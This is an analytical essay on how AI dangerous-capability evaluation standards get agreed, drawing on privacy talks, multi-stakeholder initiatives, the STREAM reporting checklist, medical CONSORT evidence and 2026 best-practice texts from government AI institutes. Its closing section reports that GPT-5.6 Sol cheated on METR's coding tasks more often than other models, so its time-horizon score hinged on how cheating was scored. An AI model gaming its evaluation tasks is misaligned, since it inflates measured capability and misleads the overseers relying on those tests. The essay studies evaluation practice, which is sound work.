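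On 16 June 2015, after 16 months, all the privacy advocates who had taken part throughout withdrew. EFF (2015), a digital rights group, published their joint statement, which nine people signed. The signatories came from organisations including EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Consumer Federation of America.

The talks broke down over consent. The advocates wanted companies to ask people's permission before using facial recognition on them in many settings. They reported that industry participants could not agree on any concrete scenario in which a company should have to ask, even one in which companies a person has never heard of track them down a public street and identify them by name.

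Yet most leading companies already turned facial recognition on only if customers chose it, according to Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown Law, one of the nine, in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. He added that the trade associations had taken a less protective position than the companies they represented. The blocking argument suggests a reason, although this is conjecture. An association that needs its members' support may adopt the position of its least willing member. If the forum then needs the association's consent, that member in effect blocks the rule for everyone.

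AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015) quoted an industry group that still expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and some control over sharing. In June 2016 NTIA announced that the remaining participants had reached consensus. NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* covers all four topics.

| Issue | What the final text asks of companies |
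|---|---|
| Transparency | Encourages them to publish a policy on how they collect, store and use facial data |
| Notice | Encourages concise notice where they use the technology on their premises |
| Data security | They "should" have reasonable safeguards |
| Sharing | Encourages them to let people control sharing with unaffiliated companies that lack the data |
| Consent to enrolment | Encourages them to consider "voluntary or involuntary enrollment" |
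| Use in decisions on jobs, credit or housing | Encourages them to consider whether such use may occur |
| Detecting shoplifting and fraud | Outside the document's scope |

Under the NTIA's recommendations for commercial facial recognition, a shop could enrol every customer without asking and still follow the clause on enrolment, as long as it had considered the matter. The Consumer Federation of America objected in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) that consumers "have no say" under these practices. It also pointed out that companies need not let people review or delete their data; the recommendations only encourage companies that offer this option to disclose it.

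The drafters said that detailed practices were not feasible because the technology's uses ranged from logging in to an account to controlling entry to a building. This is a fair reason not to set one retention period for all facial data, for example, but it doesn't explain why the participants couldn't agree on the single, specific case of the stranger in the street. Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices* quotes an advertising industry executive who defended the 28 months of talks mainly by pointing to what the participants had learned about consumers' expectations.

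The Do Not Track rules lost potential adopters when the DAA left the group, but the NTIA forum could finish its code after the privacy advocates left, because the companies that would have to follow it were still there. A voluntary standard depends more on the companies than on their critics, and both sides know this while they negotiate. The NTIA text is poor evidence of what a mixed forum would write, since the parties with the strictest demands had gone. The 16 months in which the advocates had failed to get agreement on even one case are better evidence.

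### A review of forty initiatives

MSI Integrity's review is useful because it covers a whole class of forums, whereas two failures could be bad luck. The organisation grew out of a project that began at Harvard Law School in 2010. The review examined 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments on matters affecting human rights, including Fairtrade International, the Rainforest Alliance and the Fair Labor Association. Each had at least two groups, such as industry and civil society, in its main decision-making body. Most worked in farming, forestry, fishing, mining, energy or consumer goods, and only one was specific to technology.

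Over a decade, the researchers analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings. They also invited the initiatives to check the data about themselves. MSI Integrity explains that the researchers judged the initiatives largely by public documents because they lacked the resources to measure the effects of all 40 on the ground.

They concluded that the initiatives had failed to hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse. Many standards were weak, and the causes included ambiguous language, provisions that lacked detail, and important requirements that were optional. Their wage example closely resembles the "sufficient time" problem. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, more than half mentioned or loosely encouraged a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

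MSI Integrity also found that decision rules could favour existing arrangements. Civil society members had to win a majority or a consensus for any major reform, while opponents could delay it and use up the reformers' limited money and time. In the worst cases, companies that did not want to address abuses withdrew. Of the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main body, only 13% included the people whose rights were at stake on it.

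However, MSI Integrity examined whether the initiatives protected people, which is a different question from whether forums agree on the substance of AI standards. A precise standard can still fail to protect people if nobody enforces it or it covers too little. MSI Integrity did not report how many of the 40 sets of standards were vague. The wage comparison directly concerns wording, but it covers only eight initiatives.

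Bennett Freeman, who helped found or run four of the best-known initiatives, disputed the verdict in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. He argued that the founders meant the initiatives as a first baseline, which laws would reinforce when possible, and that it is hard to demonstrate the abuses an initiative has prevented. Freeman is defending his own work, but his second point is sound and makes any overall verdict of failure less certain. His first point partly supports the sceptics, because he concedes that the voluntary texts were never meant to be enough.

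### The same complaint about AI standards

Some of the experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed about standards for fairness in language models see a similar pattern in AI. One said that standards bodies tend to decide what counts as a "proper procedure" and leave the substantive ethical questions alone. For instance, an existing ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness. Other interviewees thought this restraint sensible because countries' values and equality laws differ. One of them said that a hiring test that follows a common American rule of thumb would be illegal in Britain.

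One interviewee contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society representatives who struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Large companies can also place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes, since each country has one vote in ISO and IEC. These disadvantages make it hard for civil society groups to sustain an objection, which they must do to block a formal consensus.

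This evidence applies only partly to tests of dangerous capabilities. What counts as fair is a dispute about values, whereas evaluators can measure how a larger computing budget affects a cyber test. Roberts and Ziosi also think that formal bodies should concentrate on higher-level process standards and leave detailed test methods to more agile institutions. On their account, a procedural standard may reflect a sensible division of labour as well as a failure to agree. That division works only if the other institutions set the detailed methods and outside evaluators have the access to models they need to apply them. Kalkar and colleagues point out that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few frontier companies, and they want policymakers to change this. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they have an interest in stronger rules, but they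 name specific problems, such as some developers allowing very little time for testing.

### How far the case holds

People remember walkouts better than dull successes, so the best-known cases may overstate how often forums fail. Suppose 70 of 100 forums agree on technical detail and 30 fail. If campaigners and journalists write about every failure but only a tenth of the successes, a reader will find 30 failures and 7 successes, and may conclude that about 80% of forums fail when the true share is 30%. Do Not Track and the NTIA talks are well known partly because they broke down in public. Both also concerned privacy, where a strict rule threatened the way companies made money. The drug regulators' council has produced detailed guidelines for decades but is less well known outside its industry. MSI Integrity's review is less affected by this bias because it did not select initiatives for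 having failed.

Vague texts can also become precise. The Do Not Track group had no agreed definition of tracking when the DAA left, but it later wrote one. One of the eight supply-chain initiatives adopted a deadline for a living wage, which we would not expect under a strict version of the blocking argument.

The example of the five parties leaves out two ways a forum could agree on more than the lowest limit. Parties can trade across issues, so a company with a 5-day limit might accept 20 days if evaluators promised not to reveal its technical secrets. The limits can also change, for instance if new evidence shows that short tests miss serious dangers or if a legislature threatens to impose 30 days. The argument is therefore strongest when a forum negotiates one burdensome issue at a time and the companies have little to fear from failing to agree.

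Sceptics also risk making their view impossible to refute. If they attribute every vague clause to company resistance and every precise one to the light burden it places on companies, no text can count as evidence against their view. They need to say in advance which clauses will be burdensome.

Sceptics expect forums to agree on reporting because a developer can usually report its methods and results without changing how it tests. For example, five developers might all sign a rule that each must publish how many days it gave evaluators, although the least generous might dislike the comparison. A common threshold, a guaranteed period of access or a fixed consequence for a bad result could delay a release, so sceptics expect agreements to omit these terms or leave them to each developer with words such as "appropriate". They also expect later editions to add more items to report rather than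 limits to obey. They would be wrong if a multi-stakeholder forum guaranteed evaluators more time than a leading developer had been willing to give, and that developer signed anyway.

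## The view that procedural agreement is worth having in itself

A third view is that forums should first agree on steps and disclosure, because evaluators don't yet know which technical choices are correct and will find out sooner if everyone discloses their choices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on a draft guide, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge. The previous two views treat reporting rules as second best, either as a stage on the way to technical rules or as what remains after companies have refused everything burdensome.

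In the earlier example of the ten attempts, one evaluator found a 20% chance of success and another found 89% for the same model. If both report how many attempts they allowed, readers learn that this choice could explain the whole difference, and other researchers can test whether it does, even though the evaluators haven't agreed on how many attempts to allow.

### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on the reasons

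Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, named this kind of agreement in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements", a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review. He argued that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often accept the same result in a particular case, or the same modest rule, and leave the deeper reasons unsettled. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people think we owe something to nature itself, others worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but all of them can support the same law. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021, proposing that people concerned with present harms and people concerned with long-term risks cooperate on policies both groups want.

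A rule that evaluators must state the number of attempts could attract support in the same way. A company might want to show that its low score didn't come from lax testing, a regulator might want to compare models, and a campaigner might hope to catch a company that tested too little.

Sunstein didn't think that such agreements were always enough. People can converge on something unjust or mistaken. Cases decided one at a time may also be inconsistent, and then someone has to look for a more general principle. He also discussed the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires. These abstract agreements can help people write a constitution, but they postpone the argument about particular cases. A promise of "sufficient time" for evaluators resembles the constitutional principle more than the species law. Sunstein's case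 for settling particulars therefore supports a duty to disclose the number of attempts much better than it supports vague wording.

### STREAM

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a detailed attempt to settle such particulars. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company should disclose when it publishes benchmark results on chemical and biological misuse. The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. These experts did not have to accept the final text or commit their employers to it, so STREAM is better evidence of what a well-informed group thinks companies should report than of what companies will agree to.

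The standard has 28 items in six categories.

| Category | Items | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether anyone compared an automated grader with human experts |
| Elicitation | 3 | How the evaluators prompted the model and which tools it could use |
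| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain the scores are and how many times the test was run |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long the safety team had to consider the results before release |

Some items are alternatives, since a report on a test with human graders need not give details of an automated one. For each item that applies, a grader awards 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Half a point requires everything on a short list of essentials, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list. For elicitation, the essentials include the style of prompting, the sampling strategy and the tools. Limits on the model's running time or output appear only on the longer list, so a company can earn half a point without disclosing them. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it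 to an independent body and publish that body's statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks on every item.

Three of STREAM's authors then applied it to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* Of the 23 items they counted, eight were fully met in at least one report, eight were only ever partly met, and seven were not met in any. Reporting on most individual tests was much worse than this combined result. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols, while Google DeepMind's at least partly met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

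The grading involved judgement. For most tests, two authors graded separately and then settled their differences in a meeting, occasionally by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades are a baseline and can't be used to tell whether the standard has changed anything.

Two of the gaps show how much a missing detail can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the graders added scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. OpenAI's report gave o1 and its successor o3 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picks one answer from a list. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they must identify every correct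 answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate them.

The virology case is a good argument for disclosure before standardisation. If a forum had made the one-answer format compulsory, it would have entrenched a test that couldn't distinguish the two models. OpenAI stated the format in its report, which let readers see why its scores differed from SecureBio's. But readers could not have learned from the report alone that the format mattered, because finding that out required someone with access to both models to run the harder test.

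There is little public evidence that STREAM has been adopted. Two of its authors came from SecureBio, but SecureBio's published practices for its own assessments build on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluators, and don't mention STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which found systematic gaps in reporting across 5,816 models, describes recent reporting schemes in general as "proposals on paper". McCaslin and colleagues presented STREAM as version 1 and invited others to improve it.

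### What a checklist did for medical trials

Medical researchers have tried this approach for much longer. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should report about a randomised trial. A group of trial researchers and journal editors published it in 1996, and its 2025 edition has 30 items. Many journals endorse it, but endorsement can range from mentioning it in the author instructions to requiring authors to submit the completed checklist.

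In a 2012 review for Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations of the CONSORT checklist, covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed the checklist than in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in reporting of allocation concealment, which prevents whoever enrols patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately (99% confidence interval 25% to 161%).

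These figures may overstate CONSORT's effect, because journals chose whether to endorse it, and a careful journal might have published more complete reports anyway. Fewer than 8% of the evaluations adjusted for such differences between journals.

Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, also in 2012, used a better method to separate cause from selection. They examined 955 abstracts in leading medical journals from before and after the CONSORT group issued a separate checklist for abstracts. In journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist, abstracts contained an average of 5.41 of its nine items after 23 months, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted. Journals with no enforcement policy showed no such increase. This suggests that publishing a checklist may not be enough for AI companies, which publish their own model reports and have no editor who can send them back.

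It is harder to establish whether the trials themselves improved. In 2017 Dechartres, Trinquart and colleagues analysed Cochrane reviewers' judgements of 20,920 trials. The share with unclear allocation concealment fell from 70% in 1986–1990 to 45% in 2011–2014. Among the rest, the share with inadequate concealment fell from about 33% to 12%. If only reporting had improved, we might have expected the share with inadequate concealment to rise, as more researchers disclosed poor methods. So the trials probably did improve. But we can't attribute this to CONSORT from this study, because journals also began to require advance trial registration, and training in trial methods changed over the same decades.

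The evidence from medicine therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a checklist can make reports more complete, especially when someone enforces it, and that better methods may accompany better reports. The improvement took decades, however, and AI developers release new models every few months.

### A complete report of a poor test

A developer could follow STREAM closely and still test its model badly. It gets full marks for the item on checking an automated grader if it admits that nobody checked the grader and briefly explains why. It can also explain why it never varied the test conditions or tried to get around the model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can comply even if the evaluations in it are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have the information to see the flaws, and they warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe.

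Other reporting schemes work the same way. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how thoroughly they described matters such as the auditors' identity, access and independence. A report that disclosed and justified having no outside review would have earned full marks for that item. The score makes sense as a measure of candour, but a regulator or journalist who sees only the total may mistake it for a measure of quality.

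Some supporters of common procedures share this worry. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a step-by-step protocol for planning and reporting evaluations, and they warn that factsheets completed afterwards can "wash questionable practices" and give a false sense of quality. They recommend pre-registration, in which evaluators record their goals, design and plan before running the test and later report any departures from the plan. Suppose a company runs five biological benchmarks and its model beats human experts on two of them. The company could publish only the other three, in perfect detail, without lowering its STREAM marks for those three tests. If it had registered all five in advance, readers would notice that two were missing.

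A company can undermine pre-registration by registering a weak plan or by trying out the tests privately first. Pre-registration still makes selective reporting riskier, and evaluators commit to their choices in advance without all having to make the same ones. STREAM includes a small version of this idea. To earn full marks on one item, a report must state whether the company registered in advance which results would change its conclusion.

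McCaslin and colleagues also tried to make superficial compliance difficult. They avoided questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, which a company could answer with an uninformative sentence, and instead asked for specifics such as the question-writers' expertise. Before finalising the standard, they had five people score two model reports with it and rewrote items to make the scores more consistent. These steps help with evasive reports but can't improve a test that a company has described honestly.

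The remaining defence is that readers can criticise what companies disclose. Critics who know that a company used an unchecked grader can demand a check instead of only complaining of secrecy. I find this persuasive for graders and baselines, but less so for elicitation, where the graded reports were weakest. STREAM suggests that companies may withhold elicitation details because they could help attackers or have commercial value. Both reasons may be genuine, but withholding the details deprives outsiders of the information they most need to work out which choices drive the results. An independent body could examine the details and vouch for them, though the public would then have to trust its judgement.

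### From disclosure to technical rules

If this view is right, reporting will improve first, and technical rules will follow where reports have shown that a choice matters. Allocation concealment followed roughly this path. In 1995 Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues compared 250 medical trials and found that those with inadequate concealment exaggerated treatment effects, measured in odds ratios, by 41% compared with those with adequate concealment. They could make the comparison only because enough trials had reported their methods. CONSORT asked for this information from its first edition, and Cochrane reviewers now count poor concealment against a trial.

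Automated grading may be an early case in AI. In 2025, STREAM asked companies to state whether they had checked their graders. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommended that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. An evaluator who skips the check can satisfy STREAM with an explanation but would depart from the Network's advice. However, there is no evidence that one text led to the other, and the recommendation doesn't specify how closely the grader and the humans must agree.

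Other follow-up work has also remained procedural. UK AISI describes a paper by the French member of the Network on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. The paper recommends first establishing which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then using light testing to see whether deeper testing is worthwhile. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

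The view also implies an order for setting standards. Rules on graders and answer formats should come early, because researchers can easily measure their effects. Rules on attempts and computing budgets should come after developers disclose enough about elicitation for other researchers to study it. Common thresholds should come last, since researchers can't tell from even a perfectly reported score how much harm a model would do. The view would be hard to defend if developers published their elicitation methods for several years, researchers showed how strongly those methods affect results, and forums still declined to set any limits, as the sceptics expect.

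## How much the published texts decide

Between February and July 2026, the government institutes in the International Network had their first real chance to move from general principles to technical limits. They could work from a draft guide that NIST had released on 30 January, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). Two weeks after that release, the Network published its eight areas of consensus and five open questions. In July it completed a best-practice document on automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, often with the help of another language model.

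The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says its July document builds on the NIST draft, and most sections refer readers to the draft for detail. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that ten members reached the same conclusions independently. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March but did not plan to publish them, so outsiders can't easily tell which organisations asked for which changes. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version. Both guides are voluntary. The Network notes in a footnote that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

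AISI wrote that agreement between the institutes should "enhance comparability between evaluations", so a fair test of the texts is whether two evaluators who follow them would get comparable results.

### What the institutes agreed in February

The table applies the four-question test to the eight areas of consensus that AISI published. No clause in this table or the next specifies a result that requires action, so both tables omit that question. The answers about what a clause rules out are judgements, because evaluators rarely publish what they used to do.

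| Area of consensus | Does it rule anything out? | Would results be comparable? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a clear objective before testing | Only testing without a stated purpose | No | Partly: a report shows the objective but not when the evaluator chose it |
| Report methods, choices and reasons so that others can repeat the test | Yes, keeping methods private | No, though others could repeat each test | Yes |
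| Match the model's settings to the type of evaluation | No | No | Partly, if the evaluator explains its choice |
| Check quality, for example by analysing transcripts | Yes, publishing unchecked scores | No | Only if the evaluator describes its checks |
| Describe each evaluation separately | Yes, reporting only a pooled result | No | Yes |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | Hardly anything | No | Yes |
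| Strengthen validity, including with uncertainty estimates | Yes, reporting a bare score | No | Yes, for the uncertainty estimate |
| Consider different languages and cultures | No | No | No |

Four of the eight would change what some evaluators do. Three of these concern the contents of the report, and the fourth is quality assurance, which the members expect even from evaluators with few resources.

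The clause on settings is the biggest obstacle to comparable results. The members agreed that evaluators should estimate a model's performance realistically, which could mean either its best performance or its performance in ordinary use, depending on the objective. Two evaluators can therefore both follow the clause while testing the same model under very different conditions.

AISI attributed the areas of consensus to the Network's members, but the open questions to discussions between members and the AI industry. This could mean that companies resisted going further, or equally that people at a technical meeting spent their time on what they didn't know.

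### What became more specific by July

In February the members agreed only that evaluators might need to adjust prompts and settings to draw out a model's abilities. By July the Network had a procedure for this. Under it, evaluators should divide their test items into three separate groups: two to five items for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. They should not look at the final group while tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of items in a group matters more than its share of the total.

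Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%, so reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 9 points. If the evaluator runs the same prompt on 100 new questions, the model will score about 50%.

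The Network calls tuning on the final test items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The instruction against it is therefore substantive, because it rules out something evaluators do. This is weak evidence against the sceptics, who expected later texts to add reporting requirements rather than limits on how evaluations are run. It is weak because, in a test for dangerous capabilities, the rule removes a source of inflated scores, so a developer that wants to release its model has no reason to object.

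The guidance on automated graders also became firmer. The February text didn't mention them, whereas the July document tells evaluators to check them for bias and compare them with human judgements, but sets no minimum level of agreement. For example, if a model solves 34% of the tasks, a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones will agree with humans about 92% of the time and report a score of 39%. Evaluators could either accept or replace that grader and still follow the guidance.

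The July document does not develop other themes from February. It contains no practice on languages and cultures and, unlike the NIST draft, no section on analysing and reporting results.

Researchers at Princeton University reviewed that draft practice by practice in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), and Smith (2026) summarised its main recommendations in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The next table compares some of these with the main clauses of the Network's document.

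| Text | Clause | Does it rule anything out? | Would results be comparable? | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Tune on different items from those used for the final score | Yes, tuning on the final test items | It removes one cause of inflated scores | Only with access to the splits or logs |
| Network | Mark all the models in a comparison by the same criteria | Yes, changing the marking between models | Within one evaluator's test, but not between evaluators | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the criteria |
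| Network | Validate automated graders against human judgements | Yes, using an unchecked grader | Partly, since the evaluator decides how much error to accept | Only if the evaluator reports the check |
| Network | Run multiple trials per item | Yes, a single trial | No, the evaluator picks the number | Yes, if the evaluator reports the number |
| Network | Justify having safeguards on or off | No, both are acceptable | No | Yes, if the evaluator publishes its reasons |
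| Network | Choose a way of combining trials that fits the construct | No | No | Yes, if the evaluator publishes its method |
| Network | Keep full logs | Yes, discarding them | No | No, since evaluators need not publish them |
| NIST draft | Define objectives, which may concern best-case or worst-case behaviour | Only testing without an objective | No | Partly |
| NIST draft | Quantify uncertainty | Yes, reporting a bare score | No | Yes |
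| NIST draft | Consider reporting results for each item | No | No | Yes |
| NIST draft | Make qualified claims | Yes, claims that go beyond the benchmark | No | Yes, by comparing the claim with the test |

Whether outsiders can check that evaluators follow many of the Network's clauses depends on what "document" means. The Network asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort setting (how much a model works through a problem before answering) alongside the results. For most other settings, it asks them only to document their choice, which they could do in a private file.

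The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and found that an agent often succeeds at a task in one run and fails in the next under identical conditions. According to their comment, the NIST draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network's instruction to run multiple trials is closer to what they wanted. But nothing shows that their comment influenced the instruction, and an evaluator could satisfy it with two trials.

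### What the July document leaves out

The Network limited its guidance to automated tests that already exist. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) gives the official list of what this excludes:

- building new evaluations
- interpreting results
- red-team testing, including tests of a model's safeguards
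- evaluations of agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks
- assessments that need experts to judge whether a model works at a professional level
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field

These exclusions remove much of what a regulator would want to know about a frontier model. Six leading companies define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people with limited expertise, and uplift studies are the direct way to measure that. Many tests of cyberattack skills involve agents. Because interpreting results is out of scope, the document could not have specified what score requires action.

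The Network has reasonable grounds for starting where it did. It expects automated tests to be among the first that new third-party evaluators run, and it refers readers to existing guides on uplift and agents, including ones by RAND and METR. It also says that many of its own practices apply to agents. AISI says the members will work on further best practices next, particularly for agents. In November 2026 the US agency opened a draft guide on uplift for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the US government's new term for AI. The narrow scope may therefore only reflect the order in which the institutes are working. For now, evaluators have official advice on tagging log files, but they still lack a shared rule for measuring how much a model would help someone trying to make a bioweapon.

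### How members answered the open questions

Several members addressed the February questions in their own papers, which present the views of individual institutes rather than positions of the Network.

| Question left open in February | What members have added |
|---|---|
| Should evaluators use risk models (theories of how a capability could lead to harm)? | The EU AI Office's safety unit wrote a post for the series, which Canada's institute cites on naming the risks that a test addresses |
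| What should evaluators prioritise? | France's institute advises starting from the decision that the test will inform; the July document still treats the question as open |
| What should evaluators share? | Canada's institute proposes a minimum list and describes what to withhold |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada's institute wants them to stay flexible |
| How should evaluators test AI systems as well as models? | Singapore's institute advises matching the test to the system's use |

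In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the ministry's institute says evaluators should disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any potential conflict of interest. The institute also wants confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better.

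The institute would also withhold test questions to keep developers from training on them. It thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of them to reduce this risk substantially, but says the right amount is still debated. It also distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and developers should each see, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members did for biological evaluations.

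This list would require some evaluators to disclose more, especially about their ties to developers. But the institute says disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk, and doesn't say who decides what is proportionate. On conflicts of interest, it asks only for disclosure, while the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions also cover pay that depends on the result.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with the product a company builds around a model, including its filters, tools and stored data. A model might invent a historical fact, whereas a customer-service system built on it might invent a refund policy or pay the wrong refund. The institute recommends testing the system with the same access, tools and memory it has in real use, on tasks that represent its purpose. It says standard leaderboard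 benchmarks can be a starting point but are often insufficient.

There is no universal pass mark for such varied systems, so the institute suggests two substitutes. An evaluator can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall. If one occurs, someone must address it and retest until it is resolved. This comes closer than anything in the Network's joint texts to defining which results require action, but each evaluator writes its own list. Alternatively, an evaluator can compare the system with its previous version, with people, or with similar systems. Comparison with the previous version can let small declines add up. If each update may fail up to a fifth more often than the last, five updates can raise a failure rate from 2% to about 5%.

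The institute says system results are hard to compare across deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. Its guidance on testing systems is useful for a company about to launch a chatbot, but it doesn't make results any easier to compare than they were in February.

### Two evaluators and one threshold

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of 200 cyberattack tasks. Evaluators X and Y both test its new model.

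| | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | Performance in ordinary use | The most that a determined attacker could achieve |
| Prompts | Default | Tuned on other tasks |
| Tools | None | Yes |
| Attempts per task | One | Ten, and one success is enough |
| Score, with 95% margin of error | 34% ± 6.6 points | 61% ± 6.8 points |
| Conclusion | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

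X's interval runs from 27.4% to 40.6% and Y's from 54.2% to 67.8%. Neither includes 50%, so each evaluator can be statistically confident in its conclusion. The margins reflect only chance in which tasks were in the set and how the attempts turned out, not the choice of prompts, tools or attempts. In a passage of its draft quoted in the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, NIST similarly warns that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

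Y has followed most of the Network's advice. It used separate tasks for tuning, and the Network allows evaluators to count a task as solved if any of several attempts works, as long as this fits the construct and they document it. If Y had owned only 200 tasks in total and kept 20–30% for the final score, that score would have been based on 40 to 60 tasks. Its margin of error would have grown to between 12 and 15 points, too wide to rule out a true score below 50%.

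Y's tools are a complication because they may turn the test into an agent evaluation, which the document doesn't cover. But the number of attempts can produce the whole gap without them. Suppose the model has no chance on 39% of the tasks and a 56% chance per attempt on the other 61%. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 34% of all the tasks (0.61 × 0.56). With ten, it will almost certainly solve every task that it can solve at all, or 61%.

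X departs from the document on one point, by running each task once when the Network tells evaluators to run multiple trials per item. It can easily fix this by running each task five times and averaging the results. Under the same assumptions, its expected score stays at 34% and its margin of error shrinks to about 4.5 points, so X becomes more confident that the model is below the threshold. The extra trials give a better estimate of what the model achieves in one attempt, while Y measures what it achieves in ten attempts together.

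X's default prompts are harder to defend. The Network warns that a model may not display all its capabilities under default settings, and it wants some elicitation even in tests of ordinary performance. If X had said it was looking for the model's maximum capability, its method would have contradicted its objective. Since X said it was measuring ordinary use, it can argue that most users stick to default prompts. The document therefore lets X choose its objective, but constrains X once it has chosen.

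So both evaluators can comply and reach opposite conclusions. The developer can commission X, publish an honest report and release the model without the extra safeguards. A reader who saw both reports would at least understand the difference. The Canadian institute, the source of ISED's advice on disclosure, asks evaluators to state whether they tested a single try or the hundreds of rephrased questions that someone trying to misuse a model might ask. Disclosing this helps critics of the decision, but it doesn't tell the developer which report to act on.

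The developer's threshold is also part of the problem, because "solves 50% of the tasks" doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed or whether tools can be used. If the threshold were "solves 50% of the tasks within ten attempts, with tools", Y's report would be the relevant one.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had a similar problem that June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), so poor access doesn't explain the problem. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

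METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can run.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reported that the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

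| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

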